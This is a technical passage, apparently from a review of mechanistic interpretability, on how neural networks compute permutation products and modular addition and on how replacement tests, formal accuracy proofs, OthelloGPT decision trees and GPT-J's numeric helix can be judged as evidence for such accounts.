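The two accounts agree on the result of the computation. In the 5 × 5 matrix for ab, the entry for "1 goes to 5" is a sum over the five intermediate positions, and each term multiplies an entry for a by an entry for b. One term is 1 if positions k and m coincide, and otherwise every term is 0. A coset circuit finds the same entry by subtracting one of these positions from the other and checking for zero. The earlier claim holds if "multiplies matrices" means only that the output is the matrix product. As a description of how the neurons compute that product, it is supported only for the signs, where the neurons do multiply. Wu and colleagues later repeated some of these interventions and offered an account that reconciles the two accounts above.

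### The same problem in modular addition

Zhong and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in networks that add modulo 59. They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds angles in the way that hours add up on a clock face. Their alternative, the Pizza, starts from the same circle of embeddings but averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

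The direction of this point depends on the sum and its distance from the centre on the difference. Two steps are still missing. The angle is half of what it should be, and the factor in front is negative for some pairs, which flips the point to the opposite side. Absolute values fix both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Applied to the averaged point, this gives

½|cos wa + cos wb| − ½|sin wa + sin wb| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

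The same trick with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the corresponding sine. Real networks use more terms and get a closer approximation. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 ReLU neurons served a single circle.

The score for each answer c then differs between the algorithms by one factor:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face with 12 hours, 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8. The Clock algorithm gives the answer 8 a score of 1 in each case, while the Pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The last score is 0 because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre. A Pizza network needs several circles to handle such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong at certain values of a − b, the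 difference between the two inputs.

Inserting a pure cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) removes this factor, so every pair with the same sum produces the same output, however far apart a and b are. In a Pizza network with a linear readout, replacing the activations with their averages over all pairs with the same sum makes the factor about 2/π, or 0.64, for every pair. Pairs on opposite sides of the circle gain the most, and the mean loss cannot rise, just as in the permutation network. A researcher who expected a Clock would see the loss fall and take this as confirmation, even though the test had removed the one feature of the output that distinguishes the two algorithms.

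Measurements on the network's original outputs distinguish the Pizza formula from the Clock formula. When circles were tested one at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the logits of a network with constant attention, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. A low ratio indicates a Pizza, and the ratio was 0.17 in this network and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. A replacement test could make the same distinction if the researcher inserted each formula in turn and compared the results with the network's original logits rather than the correct answers.

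Nanda and colleagues had made one such comparison and found that the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. The formula can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in a pure Pizza's logits, so their network's output is not that of a pure Pizza. This result is more specific than the 77% fall in loss.

A researcher also cannot tell from a network's design which algorithm it uses. Clocks dominated when attention was strong and Pizzas when it was weak, but after several attempts Zhong and colleagues also found a Pizza in a wide transformer with full attention.

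### Approximate cosets

The coset account cannot apply directly to addition modulo 59 or 113, because these numbers are prime and the only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron responds to in nearly the same way.

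A neuron's input weights might follow a wave with frequency 11. Modulo 66, moving 6 steps advances the angle by exactly one full turn, so 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 all get the same value and form a true coset. Modulo 67, the same 6 steps fall 1/67 of a turn short, so 0, 6 and 12 get slightly different values, and the neuron's response to a run of such numbers fades towards the ends.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and that several frequencies together single it out. The idea follows the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They estimate that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies have an even chance of separating the right answer from every other by more than 0.156 per frequency. For n = 113, ln n is about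 4.7, and the network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies.

On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one general strategy, and the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues are a version with exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues also question whether embeddings hold whole matrices. In their networks, a neuron's incoming weights follow a single wave, with different shifts for different neurons. Each shifted wave is one weighted sum of the entries of a rotation matrix.

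Their replacement test avoids the main objection to the earlier ones. They replaced each first-layer neuron's pre-activation with the sum of a fitted wave in a and a fitted wave in b, and left the ReLU in place. Neither wave contains the sum a + b, so in a network with one hidden layer the ReLU must still combine the two inputs. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and for a large part of this range all ten kept 100% accuracy after the replacement. In the later layers of deeper transformers, simple waves were not enough, and the fits had to include terms in a + b, which contain the answer.

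This is evidence about what enters the neurons, but it does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since both start from waves in a and b. The general strategy is also hard to refute, because any wave is positive on some run of neighbouring points. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their definition. Their account describes what the algorithms share by leaving out how each combines its inputs, including the dependence on a − b. They conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets for every group, but their own experiments cover only modular addition.

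## Idealised weights and proofs of accuracy

A stricter test replaces the weights instead of the activations. The inserted weights don't contain the answer, so the network's own ReLU step must still combine the two inputs. This was also true when McCracken and colleagues replaced pre-activations.

The test requires an account that specifies every weight, and neither of the accounts described so far does. The matrix account does not specify the ReLU step. The coset account requires a neuron's left and right values to cancel for certain products, but many sets of values would meet this requirement. Wu and colleagues proposed a more specific account for networks of the same design.

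### Vectors that the matrices only rearrange

The standard irrep of the permutations of five objects acts on the four-dimensional space of vectors whose five coordinates sum to zero. Projecting the five coordinate vectors onto this space gives five evenly spaced vectors, u₁ to u₅. If a permutation sends object j to position i, its matrix moves uⱼ to uᵢ, so the matrices only rearrange these five vectors. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors with this property a ρ-set, where ρ is the irrep. They extracted such sets from the weights of trained networks. For the permutations of four objects, one set formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and for the even permutations of five objects, one formed the corners of an icosahedron.

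In their account, a circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors (u, v) from a ρ-set, so five vectors need 25 neurons. (A trained network may divide one pair's job among several neurons.) All of these neurons share another vector, p. Each neuron's left value is uᵀρ(a)p, its right value is −pᵀρ(b)v, and its output weight for answer c is −uᵀρ(c)v. The circuit's score for c is therefore

score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)v × ReLU(uᵀρ(a)p − pᵀρ(b)v),

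where the sum runs over all pairs.

For the five-vector set, p is a list of five numbers that add up to 0. Suppose b acts first, sending object j to position m, and a sends position k to position i. The neuron for uᵢ and uⱼ then has pre-activation pₖ − pₘ, which is 0 when k = m, meaning that ab sends j to i. With p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), this is the coset neuron worked out earlier, apart from the order of a and b. Its output weight is −0.8 for the 24 answers that send j to i and 0.2 for the rest, so when it fires, it lowers those 24 answers relative to the others.

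### Why the score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹

A change of variables shows how the neurons work together. Let u′ = ρ(a⁻¹)u and v′ = ρ(b)v. The matrices preserve lengths and angles, so the transpose of ρ(a) is ρ(a⁻¹), and the three parts of the formula become:

- uᵀρ(a)p = pᵀu′
- pᵀρ(b)v = pᵀv′
- uᵀρ(c)v = u′ᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v′

The score is then

score(c) = −Σ u′ᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v′ × ReLU(pᵀ(u′ − v′)).

Since ρ(a⁻¹) and ρ(b) only rearrange the ρ-set, u′ and v′ run through the same pairs as u and v, in a different order. Changing the inputs changes which neuron contributes which term, but not the collection of terms. The score therefore depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. This argument fails if any pair is missing or if the neurons use different vectors p.

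For the five-vector set, we can also see why the right answer scores highest. Write g for a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The score of c is a constant minus a penalty, the sum of ReLU(p at position g(k) − p at position k) over the five positions k. For the right answer, g is the identity, so the penalty is 0. If the five values of p are all different, any other g moves some position to one with a higher value, so every wrong answer has a positive penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer has the highest score for any p in the standard irrep and others like it, but not for every irrep.

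Unlike the trace, the penalty depends on which positions g swaps. With p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the penalty is 2 if g swaps two neighbouring positions and 8 if it swaps the first and last. The trace is 2 in both cases, so both answers would get the same score under the matrix account.

Replacing each activation with its average over the 120 pairs that have the same product removes this difference. For any given answer, the average is over all g of the same type, so all ten answers that are one swap away from the right one get the average penalty, 4. The scores become a constant plus a multiple of the trace. A researcher who expected matrix multiplication would find perfect traces and probably a lower loss, even though the original circuit did not compute traces.

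The sign irrep needs only two neurons, the pair ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) and ReLU(s(b) − s(a)) from the worked example of a replacement test. The readout multiplies their sum by −s(c), and the network adds s(c), a constant called the bias, to each logit. The total is s(a⁻¹cb⁻¹).

### How this accounts for the irreps and the cosets

Both earlier findings follow from the form of the weights. The left value uᵀρ(a)p is a weighted sum of entries of ρ(a), so each neuron's weights involve only one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The left value also depends on a only through ρ(a⁻¹)u, which is the same for every a in a coset of the subgroup that leaves u unchanged, so it is constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues found.

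Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function that uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets must have the form uᵀρ(a)p, with u in a ρ-set. For a single set of incoming weights, their account therefore adds nothing to the two earlier findings combined. It does add three claims about how neurons are related: they share p, every pair is present, and the output weights follow from the incoming ones.

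It also explains which irreps the networks prefer. The standard irrep and its product with the sign irrep both have 4 × 4 matrices, but Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard irrep much more often. The smallest ρ-sets of the two differ in size:

| Irrep | Rows in matrix | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
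| Standard × sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The order of the rows matches how often the networks learned each irrep. Ordering by matrix size would instead put both 4 × 4 irreps ahead of the 5 × 5 ones. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that certain networks with polynomial activations prefer smaller irreps, but it finds the effect slight with only two inputs, and a preference for smaller irreps could not distinguish between two of equal size.

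### Replacing the weights

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 hidden neurons on the permutations of five objects. To find the ideal weights for each network, they fitted separate matrices to each neuron's left, right and output weights. Each matrix was close to rank one, so two vectors were enough to describe it. They then grouped similar vectors into clusters, checked that the irrep's matrices rearranged the clusters, and built a network that followed the formula exactly.

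In every network that fitted the account, the idealised version had a lower loss than the original. As with activations, the lower loss is weak evidence by itself, because idealising the weights evens out the margins. It is stronger evidence that the network still multiplies permutations after the researcher replaces all its weights with values that contain no products. This confirms that the described algorithm works, but a researcher could build a working algorithm that has little to do with the trained network. The researcher therefore also has to show that the idealised network is close enough to the original to explain the original's answers.

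### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring this with a formal guarantee. They wrote 102 proof strategies for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers, and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

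The method uses a program called a verifier, which takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the figure but can't raise it above the true accuracy. Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is valid but useless, and the other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these two aims conflict.

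The verifier that Wu and colleagues built for ρ-sets works in four steps:

1. Build the idealised network from the explanation.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer leads the best wrong one. Because the score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough.
3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how much any wrong answer could gain on the right one when the idealised network is exchanged for the real one.
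4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

For example, if the right answer leads by 6 in the idealised network and no wrong answer can gain more than 4 on it, the real network must also choose the right answer.

Guarantees are lost in the third step. The verifier calculates the limit from the sizes of the differences between the real and ideal weights, using the fact that ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. It has to assume that all the differences push towards the same wrong answer, although in practice many would cancel. Gross and colleagues also identify the build-up of patternless errors as a key obstacle to such proofs.

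### Results on 100 networks

These are the average results that Wu and colleagues report:

| Verifier | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | |
| Cosets | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half, with few in between. It reached 95% or more for 45 networks. The 55 networks that fit the account contribute almost the entire average, since their mean guarantee was 91.7% and 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

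The guarantee is evidence for the mechanism because the verifier reached nearly the measured accuracy without running every input. It adds no new information about accuracy, which running every input had already established. The time saved is modest. In theory, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of permutations instead of its cube, but at this size the verifier was only about three times as fast. The 0.75 seconds also exclude the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the result with the highest guarantee.

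Two types of network did not fit the account. In the first, different pairs of neurons used different vectors p. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Their vectors p all lay in a two-dimensional plane, but Wu and colleagues do not fully understand how these networks work. In the second type, some pairs (u, v) had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms. Missing pairs were more common in other groups. The account failed for 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

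The main network of Chughtai and colleagues probably isn't a pure five-vector circuit either. In such a circuit, the standard trace can explain at most about 57% of the variance in the scores, for any p. Their reported correlations imply that in their network the trace explains about 79% of the variance left after removing the sign's share. A mixture of vectors p or a larger ρ-set might account for the difference.

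All 100 networks, including the 45 that Wu and colleagues could not explain, used single irreps and had weights that were constant on cosets. Both earlier descriptions of individual neurons can therefore be correct without explaining how the network reaches its answer.

### What a guarantee of 0% means

To test the coset account, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network by averaging each neuron's left and right weights over its cosets. This network had a positive margin, but the upper limit on its distance from the real network was always larger than that margin. The coset account also omits the bias, which was large in practice, so they trained further networks without a bias, but the guaranteed accuracy was still 0%.

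This result does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. No formal rule determines how to translate an informal explanation into a proof. Where the coset account does not specify a weight, their verifier assumes the worst case, and they concede that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A better proof might derive a useful guarantee from the same account.

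They also tried to bound the loss, using two methods, and neither gave a meaningful result. The guarantees therefore cover only accuracy.

### The coset interventions on a group without subgroups

Interventions have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. The coset account cannot hold exactly for these networks, because 53 is prime.

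| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 17.2 |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
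| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

These networks had a higher loss before any intervention because they were trained for less time, but every intervention, including those in the last two rows, had the same kind of effect as in the permutation networks. Upward noise could do more harm in both tasks simply because an upward shift turns more neurons on, so more of the noise reaches the readout. This is a simpler explanation than cosets, which the greater harm had seemed to favour.

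A defender of cosets could reply that networks trained on a prime modulus have approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues argue, but then the interventions would not distinguish exact cosets from any smooth wave. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. This criticism does not affect the coset scores, which measure the weights directly.

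### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues found a similar way to explain the ReLU step in modular addition. They studied constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59, the setting in which Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had checked the ReLU layer's output by running every input, but had not explained how the layer produces it.

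As in the network that adds modulo 23, each neuron has a main frequency, an input phase φ and an output phase 2φ. The average of the two incoming waves is

½(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron with that frequency, so it only scales their total. What remains is a sum over neurons with different phases, which approximates an integral over the whole circle:

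∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes a rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve of the function inside the integral. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the width.

The integral works for the same reason as the ρ-set circuit. Substituting θ = φ + w(a + b)/2 removes the inputs from inside the ReLU and leaves cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)) outside it. The inputs only rotate the phases around the circle, and rotation leaves a full circle unchanged. In the permutation network, the inputs rearrange a finite set of vectors instead.

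Yip and colleagues used this to bound the error for all inputs without running the network on them. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights. It bounds each rectangle's error using the curve's steepest possible slope, then adds the error from output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. In their main network, the bounds for the four key frequencies were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The explanation is much more accurate than their proof can show, because the proof can't account for too much width in one place partly cancelling too little width next to it.

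They then examined 151 networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and output weights, and in 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to twice the input phases at all key frequencies. The 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, of which 82% had errors below 10%. Among that 82%, the median bound on the integration error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

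### A weaker second frequency

The integral alone did not explain the outputs. Yip and colleagues found that in their main network, the Clock formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), explained 98% of the variance in the logits, while the Pizza formula, which includes the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, explained 86%. When they split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2 and kept only |z|/2, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

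They trace the discrepancy to a weaker wave in each neuron's incoming weights, usually at twice the main frequency. By their calculation, this wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the Pizza factor is 0 and cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the extra term supports the right answer where the Pizza algorithm fails. The calculation applies ReLU to the two waves separately, but a real neuron adds them first, so the calculation is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

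An idealised network with one frequency per neuron would have lost this correction. It might still have been correct on every input because of its other frequencies, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could have missed the second wave.

Another way to remove the Pizza factor is to give each neuron separate phases for a and b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses such a network, in which the two phases are random and the output phase is their sum, and proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over both phases gives (4/(3π²)) cos(w(a + b − c)), which does not depend on a − b. The two independent phases have the same role as the two vectors u and v in the permutation circuit.

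*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy once they are wide enough. So when a wide idealised network built from cosines answers every input correctly, that is no evidence that the original network uses cosines. The only way to find out is to compare the idealised weights with the original's.

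### Phases that cancel unwanted terms

In the networks that add modulo 23, evenly spread phases cancel the unwanted terms. These networks use ReLU, but He and colleagues derived the cancellation condition for neurons that square their input, because the algebra is then exact. Besides the useful term, a squaring neuron contributes one term that depends on 2φ and one that depends on 4φ. Both cancel if, for each frequency, the points at angles 2φ balance around the circle and the points at angles 4φ do too.

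This is a weaker requirement than an even spread. Three neurons of equal strength with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees meet it. Doubling their phases gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which balance, and doubling again gives the same three angles in a different order. A ReLU neuron also contains terms in higher multiples of φ, so three phases do not cancel every term. The errors that Yip and colleagues measured come from such incomplete cancellation.

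Even perfect cancellation leaves the dependence on a − b. The squaring neurons for one frequency together give cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

Summing each cosine over all 11 frequencies gives a peak where its angle is 0 and a small negative constant elsewhere. The logits therefore have a peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8, the main peak is at 11 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 16. The correct answer still has the largest logit, and larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as desired.

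He and colleagues also changed the step that creates the products, replacing ReLU with other functions while keeping the trained weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential, but fell to roughly chance with z itself (4.1%) and z³ (3.6%). The functions that work all have an even part, which is the same for z and −z. The even part of ReLU is |z|/2. The experiment supports the claim that the products come from this part of ReLU, but it cannot distinguish between algorithms that rely on it.

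Idealised networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength show how much the arrangement of phases matters. When the networks used all frequencies and the phases were spread around the full circle, the loss was 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess. A single frequency with a full spread of phases gave a loss of 1.64.

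Cancellation is also needed for operations other than addition. *Sequential Group Composition* shows that, in networks with polynomial activations trained on any finite group, if enough neurons share an irrep, they reach their lowest loss only if everything except the product of the inputs cancels. Its construction uses 768 neurons for an irrep with 4 × 4 matrices, compared with 25 for the five-vector circuit. The matrices that describe its neurons' weights have rank one, which the paper describes as essentially equivalent to the ρ-set account.

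These explanations of addition assume that each neuron has one dominant frequency. He and colleagues give a reason to expect this, at least early in training from small random weights. Within each neuron, the frequency whose input and output phases start closest to alignment outgrows the others. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the complete addition table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency. Researchers who idealise weights this way therefore have to check the assumption in each network.

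## Predicted values for neurons in game, language and vision models

The networks described so far learned operations that mathematicians can write down in full, so a theory could predict the value of every neuron. This is rarely possible for networks that play games, continue text or classify photographs. Researchers may still understand some neurons well enough to predict their values, by fitting a decision tree or a formula to each one, or by writing a small network by hand.

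### Decision trees for an Othello network

Othello is a two-player board game played on 64 squares. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs runs from there to one of the player's own. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves with no board or rules provided. Over 99% of its predicted moves are legal. Earlier researchers found that, from the end of layer 4 onwards, a linear probe can classify each square as empty, the player's or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy.

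Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes/no questions about the position. The questions cover 320 facts: whether each square is the player's, the opponent's or empty, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped its disc. Each prediction uses at most four questions, so a tree can output at most 16 different values.

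A tree can check a simple rule with three questions. For example, C0 is a legal move along the diagonal if C0 is empty, the opponent holds D1 and the player holds E2. A line of three opposing discs requires five conditions, which is more than a tree can check. Singh and colleagues mention rules of this length as one thing their trees may miss.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, which earlier work had linked to choosing legal moves, while layers 0 to 4 mostly compute the state of the board. The trees also fitted better than two simpler methods, sparse linear regression and a standard rule-learning program.

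Singh and colleagues then replaced the values of all the neurons that passed the 70% threshold with those their trees predicted, whole layers at a time, working forwards from the first layer or backwards from layer 6. They left out layer 7 because simple rules do not describe it well. Accuracy stayed high and the KL divergence from the original outputs stayed low. When they removed the same neurons or set them to their means, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. They plot these results but do not give the numbers.

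Accuracy is a coarse measure here. If a position has K legal moves, the network should give each a probability of 1/K, but its prediction counts as wrong only if an illegal square is among its top K. A legal move can therefore lose most of its probability without causing an error. Ablation still lowered accuracy sharply, so the high accuracy with the trees' values is informative.

However, a tree for a layer 5 neuron takes the true board as input and computes whether a move is legal along some line, so the inserted value already contains part of the answer, as the entries of ρ(ab) did. The test supports the claim that the later layers can use these rules, but it does not show how the neurons combine the facts about the squares. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the network's own board information, taken from the directions that probes had found, and these fitted about as well. If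 their values were inserted, the network would still have to compute the board itself, but the replacements used the trees trained on the true board.

### Moves that are legal along one line

If a tree describes a neuron correctly, removing the neuron should affect moves made legal by the line in the rule more than moves that are legal for another reason. Singh and colleagues tested this for each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, they picked two three-square patterns that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly chose one as the target. They used the trees to find the neurons that fire for the target pattern and set those neurons to zero. They then compared positions containing only the target pattern with positions containing only the other.

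| Effect on the legal move | Target, 60 squares | Other, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Other, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

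The last two columns leave out the 12 squares around the starting discs, where the results were weaker. Singh and colleagues describe the difference as roughly five to tenfold, but this holds only for the two strictest thresholds on the remaining 48 squares. The fall in probability is only twice as large for the target pattern.

This ablation resembles inserting a wrong value. If a neuron is silent unless its pattern is present, setting it to zero gives the readout the signal for a board without the pattern. General damage would have affected both sets of positions equally, so the gap between them is evidence that the neurons support moves along particular lines.

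The effect is far from complete even on the 48 squares, where about two thirds of the target moves kept more than 10% of their original probability. Something else in the network must also support those moves. The loss on the other pattern may come from neurons that follow several rules, since a tree can describe a neuron that fires for any of several patterns.

A tree also describes when a neuron fires but not how it affects later layers. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees best matched the event "G2 was just flipped". Two added "G2 is the opponent's" to the network's running record of the board, and the other two had different effects related to G2.

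### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns to add only as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They analysed GPT-J in most detail because its neurons have the simplest design.

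They found that the activations at a number's position in the text change partly in a straight line as the number grows and partly in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They therefore described the activations for a number a as weighted sums of a itself and of cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T, which makes nine functions in all. A circle combined with a straight line is a helix, so they call this version, with four circles, a generalised helix.

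The waves resemble those in the network that adds modulo 113, but their periods suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, a number's angle depends only on its last digit. For 27 + 35, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 432, or 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of the sum, 62.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, overwrote the activations at that number's position with those the helix predicts for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. These are the rises at the best layer for each method, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts:

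| Values inserted at the first number | Rise in logit of a + b | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activations for a | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 | 37% |

This test avoids the main objection to inserting ρ(ab). The inserted values depend only on a, so GPT-J still has to add b.

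The principal components are a demanding baseline because the researcher inserts the number's actual values along the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The helix did better, although its values came from a formula. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it had no effect when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers in a shuffled order. Its success therefore depends on the order of the numbers, and nine flexible functions alone would not have produced it.

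The helix is a less complete description of numbers in general. The principal components outperformed it on three of five other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each with attention heads and a set of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the work as follows:

- A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt, where the model gives its answer.
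- The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention heads.
- The neurons in layers 19 to 27, and a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

The evidence for this division comes from replacing each neuron layer's output with a fitted helix for a + b. From layer 14 to layer 18, the replacement recovered a growing share of the output's effect, and most of that effect passed through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect went directly to the logits. The real outputs of 11 of the 28 neuron layers recovered 95% of the effect of all 28.

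For individual neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the pre-activation with this formula:

N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)]

Here t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for each of the four periods. The formula has 27 coefficients for each neuron: three slopes, 12 wave heights and 12 shifts. Four of them are redundant. The slope for a + b adds nothing because a straight line in a + b is already a sum of lines in a and b. The three shifts for period 2 add nothing because, at whole numbers, shifting a wave of that period only changes its height. The remaining 23 coefficients have to describe up to 10,000 values, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

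They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer from gradients and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons set to their means, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the pre-activations of the 4,587 neurons with the fitted values, and the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the actual pre-activations. This implies that it completed about 60% of the prompts (75% of 80%).

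The neuron test supports the helix less than it seems to, because a neuron's pre-activation is essentially a weighted sum of the activations at its position. If those activations consist of helices for a, b and a + b, the formula will fit every neuron that takes them as input. The terms in a + b also contain the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fits for neurons before layer 19 rely mostly on terms in a and b, and those for later neurons on terms in a + b. A stricter test would insert only the terms in a and b in layers 14 to 18, so that the neurons had to compute the sum, much as McCracken and colleagues did in their small networks.

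The 75% figure also comes from a model with 99% of its neurons inactive. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that when everything but a small circuit was pruned from other networks, the circuit could reach a low loss on a nonsensical task, and some of its parts took on functions they did not have in the original network. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model, which makes this problem less likely, but a neuron may still function differently when its neighbours are inactive. In one of their checks, setting some neurons to their means raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy, so the result can depend on the measure.

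### What the helix leaves open

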